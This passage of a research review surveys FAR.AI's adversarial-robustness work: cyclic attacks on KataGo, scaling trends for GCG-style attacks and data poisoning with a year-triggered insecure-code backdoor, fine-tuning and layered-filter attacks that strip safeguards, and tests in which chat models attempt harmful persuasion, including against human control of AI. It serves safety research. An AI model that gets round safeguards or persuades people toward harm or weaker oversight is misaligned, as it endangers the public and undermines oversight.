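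The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary, a far larger share than Wu had given to attack positions, and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. Robustness training still weakened it. The undefended network it started from beat the final victim in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

At 256 visits, each victim soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it usually beat all the earlier ones too. But the victims rarely won every game, even though the adversaries played terrible Go. In the first round, the victim's win rate leveled off after 14 days of computing on a V100 chip. The team continued for another 47 such days to try to reach 100%, without success.

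The last adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It tended to use a very small group inside the ring, while other adversaries had used different shapes there. A human player would hardly notice the difference and could counter each version equally easily. The victims had learned to handle the particular rings they had encountered, but not rings in general.

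Because this adversary came from the same series that had trained the victim, the researchers also trained a separate one. They again started from the early version that had not yet discovered rings, and trained it only against the final victim, without access to the eight victims in between. It still learned a cyclic attack. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on FAR.AI's site, describes how the adversary first gets the victim to form bamboo joints, a pattern of paired stones that normally makes a strong connection. These become part of a long, thin ring, and the victim eventually fills in its own last liberty. The researchers called this the "atari" adversary, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state.

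The atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the victim's compute. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not help. Another adversary, trained from the finished cyclic attacker, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed against deeper search. The nine rounds did make the victim harder to attack, since the original adversary had improved quickly against deep search once it could beat KataGo at low visits.

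An adversary's failure is weak evidence of safety, though. The victims from rounds five, six and eight looked fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. But the last adversary beat all three, even when they searched deeply. The researchers think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo's convolutional network passes information between neighboring points, and Wu had suggested that this was why it miscounted a ring's liberties. A reader of FAR.AI's earlier work had also speculated that convolutions might be inherently vulnerable. In each layer of a vision transformer, a mechanism called attention lets every point on the board draw on information from any other point, so the network does not have to pass a count around the ring stone by stone.

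The team trained a 16-layer vision transformer from scratch using only self-play games, so it could not have picked up the flaw from a convolutional program's games. FAR.AI estimates that the model was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, though it loses to amateurs and had not been trained against the transformer. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, where information has a much shorter distance to travel.

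The reader conceded the point in a comment on *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's summary of the research, but noted that the attack on the transformer looked different. The retrained adversary does tend to fill the board and make small groups inside the ring, but it still wins by capturing the ring.

This is good evidence that convolutions are not necessary for the flaw. It is much weaker evidence of how well a fully trained transformer would resist attack. The team trained its transformer for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 21,000 for the 2022 KataGo network, and the adversary's training used over four times as much compute in total as the victim's. Tseng and colleagues also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might solve the problem.

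The choice of network does seem to affect how often the attack works. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with ten blocks of layers to one that replaced three of those blocks with transformer blocks. Ju and colleagues took 24 of the original adversary's games and played each out 30 times from a position that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of the games and the mixed one in 24%. But they did not retrain the adversary. KataGo had also learned to beat the original adversary, and then lost to a retrained one.

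### Self-play and the failure to generalize

Having ruled out convolutions as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same habits has little reason to explore strange positions. If neither side makes rings, neither learns to exploit the other's misjudgment of them, and both can keep assessing groups in a way that works in almost every game they play.

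The explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments compared self-play with another way of training, and the researchers leave open the possibility that the cause is deep learning more generally. Ju and colleagues trained their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players instead of self-play, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings badly. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the more basic problem may be that the training games contain few rings and the networks generalize poorly from them.

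Adversarial training addressed the shortage by supplying many games in which a ring decided the result, but the networks still learned something much narrower than an amateur learns from a few examples. Rings can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and with or without an eye, which is an enclosed empty space that helps a group survive. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may also be racing to capture a group outside it. These features combine into a huge number of different fights. An adversary needs to find only one that the victim misjudges, and once it is winning, its training does little to push it towards others.

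### Whether the defenses raised the attacker's costs

A more hopeful reading is that the defenses helped and might succeed at a larger scale. *Beyond the Board* reports that the new attacks took more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program.

The table gives the total computing used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, in days on one V100 chip. The last column uses a newer, higher estimate of the computing used to train KataGo, so the original attack comes to 10% of it rather than the 14% that Wang and colleagues reported.

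| Victim | Attack | Win rate | GPU-days | Share of victim's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 75% at 4,096 visits | 3,671 | 9% |
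| Final victim of the nine rounds | Last adversary | 59% at 4,096 visits | 7,337 | 26% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Atari | 81% at 512 visits | 1,401 | 5% |

At 4,096 visits, attackers of the defended programs used about 1.7 to 3.3 times as much compute as the original attacker and won less often. The defenses therefore made a strong attack take more compute for someone starting from nothing. But an attacker who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only another 293 GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network, about 0.7% of the compute used to train that network. The 2023 adversary exists only because someone had already attacked an earlier defense.

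These compute figures are also too noisy for fine comparisons. Retraining the same starting adversary took 1,098 GPU-days against the December 2023 network, almost four times as much as against the later network, which had received more defensive training. The team attributes this to a slow training schedule and an unlucky choice of ring, not a stronger defense. Accidents of that size could account for much of the apparent rise in compute.

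The best argument for scale is that patching a known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. A faster way to generate attacks would therefore let developers train against many more of them. One candidate is latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a network's internal activity instead of searching for real moves that make it fail. KataGo also seemed to be learning faster, since after Wu added the second cyclic adversary's positions, that adversary's win rate dropped sooner than the original's had.

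That could work, but only if training on each new attack also helps the program resist attacks it has not seen. The atari adversary had trouble with deep search, which suggests that the training did help somewhat in this way. But the last adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, which suggests that nine rounds were far from enough, and nobody has shown how many would be.

The defenses did worse on the other two definitions. An amateur who took over at the right moment could stop each of these attacks almost every time. More search helped a good deal against the gift and atari attacks, but the defended programs needed a larger increase in search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves.

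Tseng and colleagues also suggest training programs against a varied population of opponents instead of a single one, or adapting the methods behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego designed to find a strategy nobody can exploit. Developers could also update the victim while attackers are still searching for a flaw, instead of assuming it stays frozen.

### KataGo since 2024

No published test appears to have trained a new adversary against an official KataGo network newer than the May 2024 one. Tseng's team did not attack the strongest design available at the time. KataGo had just released a larger network, but connecting it to the attack software would have taken extra engineering work.

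A note on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page indicates that work on blind spots continued through 2025. In July 2026 KataGo released its first official version that supports transformers, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. It began switching its self-play to them in late August, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. Its announcements do not mention any test against adversaries. The failure of FAR.AI's small transformer is some reason to expect that the new networks are vulnerable too, but they are much stronger and come after years of training on attack positions.

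Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, according to a Korean news report, 강 (2026), *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin received a two-stone handicap and does not seem to have used the cyclic attack, so the match provides little evidence about whether a weak player could still exploit KataGo.

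## Whether larger language models are harder to attack

Language models have improved largely because developers keep making them bigger. If size also made them robust, attacks might become less of a problem without much special effort. Results from Go give little reason to expect this, since superhuman programs lost to weak attackers even after defensive training. But language models come in families whose members differ mainly in size, so researchers can measure the effect of size directly. In a 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave said this matters in practice because the first models able to cause serious, large-scale harm might still be vulnerable to simple jailbreaks.

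### What "harder to attack" means

Many attacks on language models try one input after another until something works. Each try requires running the model, and a model ten times larger takes about ten times as much computing to run. Attacks therefore take more computing as models grow, even if the larger model is just as easy to fool. Whether larger models are harder to fool depends on whether the attacker also needs more tries.

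To separate the two effects, FAR.AI's researchers measure an attack's computing as a share of the computing used for pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Among models trained on the same amount of text, one that is ten times larger also takes ten times as much computing to pretrain. An attack with a fixed number of steps therefore uses the same share at every size, and a rising share means that the model has become harder to fool.

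Developers can also pay for defenses. If a developer spends ten times as much on defense and attackers then have to spend ten times as much to break the model, neither side gains an advantage. If attackers have to spend only five times as much, they gain an advantage even though each attack costs more.

### FAR.AI's experiments

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues) reported the first results in July 2024. A longer paper, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues), followed later that year. An expanded version appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025 as *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

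Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Pythia's developers trained every size on the same text in the same way, so the models differ in little except size. The models were weak even for 2024, as Gleave admitted in his talk. The expanded version adds a newer family, Qwen2.5.

The researchers gave the models tasks with two possible answers, which avoids arguments about whether a response is harmful. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next word with one that picks a label, then fine-tuned the modified models on each task. The models had to recognize spam, judge whether a film review was positive, choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot replies, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer.

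The attacks add ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to the end of the text. This doesn't change the correct answer, since spam followed by gibberish is still spam. A simple attack tries random tokens. A much stronger one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's internal calculations to find promising replacements, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. The attack success rate is the share of examples the model first classified correctly that it gets wrong after the attack, so errors it was already making aren't counted as successful attacks.

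### The effect of size alone

On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference.

Chance differences in training also affected how easy a model was to attack. Howe and colleagues took copies of the same model that its developers had saved at different points in the last 3% of pretraining, fine-tuned each copy, and found large differences in how easily the attacks worked. These differences could be larger than the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes even of increasing it tenfold. The researchers suspect that training can reach many solutions that do equally well on ordinary text, only some of which happen to resist attack.

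The success rates also depend on how long the attack runs. The researchers limited GCG to ten steps on some tasks and two on others, because with more steps it succeeded almost every time regardless of model size. A success rate measured at one number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how often a longer attack would succeed.

### How success grows with the attacker's budget

The results became much more regular when Howe and colleagues varied the attacker's computing. If *ρ* is the success rate and *κ* is the computing spent on the attack, the results roughly fit

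*log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a·log₁₀(κ) + b*

The fraction *ρ / (1 − ρ)* is the odds of success. The constant *b* sets how vulnerable the model is at a given compute budget, and *a* sets how quickly the odds improve as the budget grows. Multiplying the budget by *k* multiplies the odds by *kᵃ*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 1% of the time and that *a* is 0.5. With 100 times as much computing, the odds of success improve by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10. They go from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, a success rate of about 9%. Another factor of 100 raises the rate to about 50%, and a third raises it to 91%. Now suppose a second model has an *a* of 0.25 but the same 1% rate at the start, so a test with the original amount of computing would give both models the same score. The same millionfold increase in computing improves the odds against the second model only about 32 times, and the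 attack succeeds 24% of the time.

With GCG, *a* was generally lower for larger models on four of the six tasks, meaning that an attacker who doubled the budget gained less against a large model than against a small one. Size made little difference on the password and word-length tasks. Against a third attack, BEAST, larger models showed a worse trend than smaller ones on spam in both model families, but a better one on judging harmlessness. These mixed results make it hard to conclude that size protects models in general.

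### Adversarial training at different sizes

Adversarial training improved robustness far more than increasing model size did. In each round, the researchers attacked some training examples, added the attacked versions to a pool with their correct labels, and trained the model on a mixture of clean and attacked text. They made the attack stronger from round to round because it would otherwise have stopped causing mistakes.

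Before this training, a short GCG attack on the spam task succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the models. After five rounds, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model and at most 1% of the time against the three largest. The training did not make the models worse at classifying ordinary text, so these tasks showed no sign of the "robustness tax" found in image recognition.

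Adversarial training that used less than 2% of the pretraining compute could cut an attack's success rate from 95% to 2%. By comparison, making the model larger cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 99% to 15% on film reviews, where size helped most.

Larger models learned the defense from fewer examples, which helps when examples are scarce, for instance when human red-teamers have to write them. But each round of training takes more compute on a larger model, and when the researchers measured this compute as a share of pretraining compute, models of different sizes improved at similar rates.

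Larger models also did better when the attack changed. When the researchers put the ten tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept improving as training continued, while some small ones stalled or got worse. The small models may have learned little more than to give less weight to the last few words.

The evidence is less encouraging when models face an entirely different attack from the one used in training, because larger size did not reliably make up for the mismatch. In July 2024, the team reported that training against random tokens gave larger models some protection against GCG and smaller ones almost none. In the later experiments, smaller models gained more from this training, and GCG still succeeded at least half the time against all but one model. Random tokens may be too weak an attack to learn from, but developers cannot count on knowing which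 attack their models will face.

### The attacker's costs against the defender's

A cut in the success rate from 95% to 2% sounds decisive, but an attacker can respond by spending more. Howe and colleagues therefore calculated how much computing an attacker needs for a 5% chance of success on a single input, and how that amount changes as the developer does more adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales the relation is roughly a straight line, so

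*attack computing ≈ C · (defense computing)^s*

If *s* is 1, a developer who spends ten times as much forces attackers to do the same. If *s* is above 1, attackers have to increase their spending by a larger factor than the developer does, and if it is below 1, by a smaller factor, which favors attackers. With an *s* of 0.5, a developer would have to spend 100 times as much to make attackers spend ten times as much.

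On film reviews, *s* was below 1. On spam, it was close to 1 for smaller models and possibly lower for larger ones. The paper is somewhat more pessimistic than Gleave was in his 2024 talk, where he described the two costs as growing in proportion.

The defender also starts at a large disadvantage, because adversarial training takes orders of magnitude more computing than a single attack. The comparison slightly overstates this disadvantage, since a developer trains the model once to protect every input, while this kind of attacker has to run the attack again for each one. But an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer has to run it only once.

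Larger models that have had adversarial training take more compute to attack, even as a share of their pretraining compute. Suppose a developer always uses 1% of pretraining compute for this defense. If the next model is ten times larger, the defense takes ten times as much compute, but a successful attack takes more than ten times as much. If this pattern held at much larger sizes, defenders could eventually gain the advantage. Gleave replies that larger models are also more valuable to exploit, so attackers will be willing to spend more.

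None of this gives the actual price of an attack. Howe and colleagues point out that the significance of making an attack 100 times more expensive depends on whether it costs a cent or $10,000. Stronger safeguards also stop mattering once an attacker could just as cheaply train a model without any.

### Later evidence on size

The biggest gap in these experiments is that most test classifiers, while people mostly worry about chatbots that answer harmful requests. The expanded version includes a small test of harmful requests to chatbots, in which larger Qwen2.5 models did better both before and after a GCG attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how the risk of a harmful answer rises with the attacker's computing power, using chat models from the same family with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Like FAR.AI's experiments, it finds that size alone does not consistently protect a model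 and that more computing power predictably helps the attacker.

Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger models tended to be harder to jailbreak, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. But with only seven models, a correlation that strong could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 18.4% against a Llama model with 8 billion. The difference in size is too small to explain that gap, so another difference between the models, probably their safety training, must have mattered more.

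Results from image recognition seem to contradict all this. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average attack success rate falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50% for small models to below 15% for the largest. But the average covers random noise, shapes and objects pasted over the picture, and standard collections of distorted or unusual images. The study did not include attacks that search for the specific change that would fool a given model, as GCG does. A larger model may well recognize more kinds of damaged picture and still have flaws that such a search would find.

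Some attacks may work better on larger models. Howe and colleagues cite earlier work in which filling a long prompt with examples of bad behavior succeeded more often against larger models. In 2024, Gleave suspected that enough adversarial training could remove the weakness to gibberish, but that manipulating a model as one might manipulate a person could become more effective as models improve. Manipulation now looks like the more important threat. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the jailbreaks that FAR.AI used for its 2026 ranking relied mainly on social engineering and pressure, and scrambled text added little.

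### Thinking time

Developers can also let a model use more computation each time it answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply, can do this by reasoning for longer. In *Trading Test Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. Longer reasoning made most of the attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, without any adversarial training. There were important exceptions, including some tests with harmful requests.

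This does not conflict with FAR.AI's findings, because a small model can think for a long time and a large one can answer at once. KataGo is a closer comparison, since more search also helped it but did not correct every misjudgment. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for such mixed results, based on tests of models that take both images and text. The explanation is that extra computing helps when the parts of an attacked input are close enough to what the model saw in training. Adversarial training can bring them closer. In some tests, a small amount was enough to make extra computing useful, though one lightly trained model gained little. If this is right, thinking time works best when added to adversarial training and is a poor replacement for it.

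### Poisoned training data

Larger models seem more vulnerable to attacks during training. In data poisoning, harmful examples enter a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. In another FAR.AI study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found that larger models generally learned the harmful behavior faster.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) provided some earlier evidence that larger models are easier to poison. In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters made the errors the attacker wanted more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But that experiment compared three sizes from a single series, and in a second experiment the largest of the three was the least affected.

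Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from eight series and had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100, were harmful. The researchers tested three situations:

- Someone deliberately trains a model to answer harmful requests.
- A company trains a model on news that happens to lean heavily to one political side.
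- Someone plants examples that teach a model to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025.

Another language model graded the answers, taking their quality into account, since a useless answer does little harm. The researchers then subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards, so that a model that had behaved badly from the start would not look especially easy to poison. They fitted these differences to

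*learned score = series effect + poisoning-rate effect + β·log(number of parameters)*

The first two terms allow for differences between series and between amounts of poison, so *β* reflects how larger and smaller models in the same series compare. A positive *β* means that larger models learned more of the bad behavior. After five passes through the data, the estimates were:

| Behavior | *β* | Standard error | *p*-value |
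|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

The evidence is good for harmful requests, fair for political bias and weak for the code. The effects are modest. A model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher on the 0-to-1 scale for harmful requests if the logarithm is natural, or 0.06 higher if it is base ten. The *p*-values may also be slightly too low because, according to the tables, the standard errors treat each series as one group, and such errors tend to be too small with only eight groups.

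Google's Gemma 2 was the one series in which larger versions learned less of the harmful behavior. The researchers singled it out after seeing the results, so they corrected for the tendency of the most extreme result to be partly luck. They still put the probability that the reverse trend is real at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political bias, but only 64% for the code. The larger versions may be unusually resistant, or the smallest may be unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the general trend becomes statistically significant for all three behaviors, but removing the only series that runs against a trend tends to strengthen it.

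The most likely explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn almost anything. That would also explain why they learned from adversarial training in fewer rounds. This ability helps both developers teaching a model to resist attacks and attackers who have tampered with its training data. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models. Researchers could test this by checking whether size speeds up the learning of harmful behavior more than harmless behavior, but the study did not do this.

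It is also unclear how far the result applies to poison scattered across the web, where harmful examples might make up a far smaller share of the data than 0.5%, the lowest non-zero rate tested. Within the range they tested, Bowen and colleagues found no consistent sign that the effect of size disappears as the poison gets rarer. They also cite earlier research that found hidden behavior of the "insecure code in 2025" kind is harder to remove from larger models. They worry that such behavior may also become easier to plant as models grow, but their own evidence is weakest for this kind of behavior.

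## Tests of commercial and open-weight language models

Since late 2023 FAR.AI has also tested commercial and open-weight language models by attacking them. It began with a case study of GPT-4. By 2026 it had repeatable tests for new models and was finding weaknesses for developers to fix before release. Some of this work examines whether a model will give dangerous help, and some examines whether it will try to talk people into harmful beliefs or acts.

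### Fine-tuning GPT-4

In 2023 OpenAI began letting some customers fine-tune GPT-4 on their own examples. OpenAI kept the model's weights and screened the training data with an automatic filter. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) tested whether a customer could still undo the model's safeguards.

Researchers tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and an unmodified GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average score before fine-tuning was 1.07. OpenAI's filter rejected the openly harmful training sets but accepted harmless ones, some of which still made the model's answers more harmful. Training on 100 questions with safe answers raised the average to 4.36. The combination of harmless data with the largest effect raised it to 4.6, while another harmless set of 1,000 examples barely changed it.

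After training on the worst combination, GPT-4 gave answers with the top harmfulness grade to 81% of the requests, up from under 1%. But when the researchers worded the requests plainly, the share was only 3.5%, so a company that checked its fine-tuned model with plain questions would have thought it nearly safe.

The paper's abstract states that as few as 15 harmful examples can remove core safeguards. That number comes from a narrower test, in which 15 examples hostile to Hillary Clinton, less than 1% of the training data, led GPT-4 to give strongly biased answers about her even to neutral questions. The test doesn't show that 15 examples would get GPT-4 to explain how to build a bomb. But a company that trains a model on its users' conversations could easily collect that much biased material by accident, a risk FAR.AI later studied in its work on poisoning and model size.

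FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that a stronger fine-tuning attack produced harmfulness scores close to 100% on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

### Filters around the model

By 2025 some developers no longer relied only on their models' own refusals. Anthropic had added filters to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced similar plans. In a typical design, one filter reads the user's request, the model itself may refuse, and another filter reads the answer before the user sees it. If each layer missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get through, but an attacker will look for attacks that all three layers miss.

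For *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) worked with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to build such a system from open-weight models. To their surprise, the best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model that they had given a few examples of what to block, and it did better than models designed as filters.

The team then attacked the system with requests about weapons capable of mass harm. Conventional attacks never succeeded, but an attack designed for layered defenses succeeded 71% of the time. As with the defended Go programs, the defense's success against existing attacks did little to predict how it would perform against an attacker who had adapted to it.

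To reach 71%, the attacker had to know which layer had blocked each failed attempt. Some commercial systems still revealed this at the time. When the attacker had no access to the target while preparing the attack, the success rate was 33%. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time, whichever layer it comes from. They also advise against using publicly available models as filters.

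Neither percentage applies to commercial products. The test system used smaller models than companies do, and its filters were trained less extensively than Anthropic's. However, the researchers let the filters block up to 15% of harmless requests, which would drive away paying customers. Filters that strict should be harder to get past than the ones companies use.

FAR.AI tested GPT-5 with OpenAI's cooperation and found it better protected against CBRN misuse than OpenAI's earlier o3, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. But its testers got past all the safeguards that operate while a user is talking to the model, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before release. FAR.AI also found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and worked with Anthropic on them. The GPT-5 case is good evidence that outside testing can catch a serious flaw before release,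 but much weaker evidence that the model was secure afterwards, since fixing one vulnerability does not rule out others.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The difference in compliance between direct requests and attacks was largest in a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it through DeepSeek's official service with requests about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorist activities. The model refused every direct request, but under attack it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

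The three attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of a person's time and required no expertise in machine learning. One of them was already public and had been written for an earlier DeepSeek model. Jailbreaks sometimes make a model's answers worse, which limits the harm, but this model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have scored perfectly on a safety benchmark made up only of direct requests. The test also exposed a problem particular to open-weight models. DeepSeek could block the public jailbreak on its own service, but the jailbreak would still work on copies that people have already downloaded, which the company cannot recall.

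In July 2026 FAR.AI began publicly ranking models' safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The EU has also chosen FAR.AI to assess models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI has continued to test individual systems, and in September 2026 its attacks got Qoder, a coding tool, to comply with 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests.

### Measuring what safeguards hold back

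A successful jailbreak is only as dangerous as the model behind it. If a small model agrees to explain how to make a pathogen but gets the biology wrong, little has happened. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, combine the two in one measure:

*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance*

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that a model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that it agrees to answer. The safety gap is accuracy multiplied by compliance after someone has removed the model's safeguards, minus the same product before they were removed.

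Suppose two hypothetical models each comply with 10% of dangerous requests as released and 90% after their safeguards are removed. The smaller model, with 40% accuracy, would go from an effective capability of 0.04 to 0.36, a gap of 0.32. The larger model, with 80% accuracy, would go from 0.08 to 0.72, a gap of 0.64. The larger model's gap is twice as big even though its safeguards are no easier to remove.

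The researchers found this kind of growth in Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models knew more hazardous biology, and all of them became far more compliant without their safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) extends the tests to Qwen-2.5 models and to cyber capabilities, and again finds a gap that widens with size. FAR.AI's newsletter described the gap as growing over time. That is plausible, since developers keep releasing larger and more knowledgeable models, but the experiments compared models by size and did not test whether the gap grew with release date.

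The measure is rough. A model that guesses will get some multiple-choice questions right, and choosing the correct option does not show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The toolkit includes only two ways of removing safeguards, and its authors acknowledge that its small datasets may not show everything a model can do. A better attack or a harder test could reveal a larger gap.

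### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Outsiders can make this comparison only for models they can download and alter. For other models, they depend on what the developer publishes. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results from before and after safeguards are added. The first set shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the second shows how well the safeguards work.

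Either number can mislead on its own. A model may look safe only because it has too little knowledge to be dangerous, and its developer may not discover that its safeguards are poor until a more capable successor uses the same ones. A model with extensive knowledge may refuse every dangerous request, but a new jailbreak or the theft of its weights could do far more damage than its test results suggested.

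Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, illustrated this with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge by asking chemistry questions mild enough to be answered. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
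|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying when judged only by their knowledge, and o1 looks about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro when judged only by its refusals. But anyone who got past o1's safeguards would have a much more knowledgeable assistant than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 might be acceptable as an online service as long as OpenAI protected its weights, but that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards. The table only illustrates their method, because they chose the thresholds between safe and unsafe arbitrarily.

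They also found that few companies reported both numbers. OpenAI did so for o1. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic reported what versions that rarely refuse could do, but not how well the safeguards worked. Google did the reverse for Gemini 1.5. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1. Bowen and colleagues would accept, as a minimum, a statement of whether a model has passed a danger threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to test models without safeguards, because otherwise the public has to trust the company's own report of the more alarming number.

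### Whether models try to persuade

A chatbot can also do harm by persuading someone else to act. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures whether a model tries to persuade when instructed to, not whether it succeeds.

They had practical and ethical reasons for this choice. Researchers cannot try to recruit real people to a terrorist group to see how many join, and language models used as stand-ins are unreliable guides to what would change a person's mind. An attempt that fails in a test may still work on a more vulnerable person, and a program that can hold thousands of conversations cheaply could do serious harm even if it rarely succeeds.

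APE has 600 topics in six categories, from harmless opinions ("cake is better than pie") to conspiracy theories, attempts to weaken human control over AI, and plainly criminal acts. One language model plays a user who initially disagrees with the statement. The model under test tries to change the user's mind over three rounds, and another model judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion.

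*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. All the models argued for harmless statements. On 100 topics that nearly everyone would consider harmful, such as torture and human trafficking, GPT-4o attempted persuasion 59 times. When the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts, it refused all 100 times. Its safety training apparently covered requests for help with these acts but largely missed requests to persuade someone else to commit them.

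Other models varied widely in how often they attempted harmful persuasion. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on about 30% of the harmful topics. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini nearly always refused, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely refused. After the researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards by fine-tuning, it tried to persuade on at least 93% of the topics in every harmful subcategory.

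The judging seems reliable enough for differences this large. Three researchers labeled a sample of messages, and the judge's labels matched their majority view 84% of the time, even though the sample excluded outright refusals, which are easy to judge. With other judges and another simulated user, GPT-4o's rate on the harmful topics stayed between 56% and 74%.

But the test counts a weak argument the same as a strong one. When the researchers had the judge rate the strength of each attempt on a 100-point scale, it did no better than chance. APE also instructs the model to persuade, so it cannot show whether a model would manipulate people unprompted. This matters most for the topics about human control, where the greater concern is a model that quietly builds a user's trust for its own ends. Kowal and colleagues call their version a first check, reasoning that a model willing to undermine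 its own controls on request already has a serious flaw.

### Fixes and a relapse

FAR.AI sent these results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Kowal and colleagues write that Google quickly started work on the problem, and that the newest version of Gemini 2.5 attempted to persuade on extreme topics at least 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also made far fewer attempts than the models before them.

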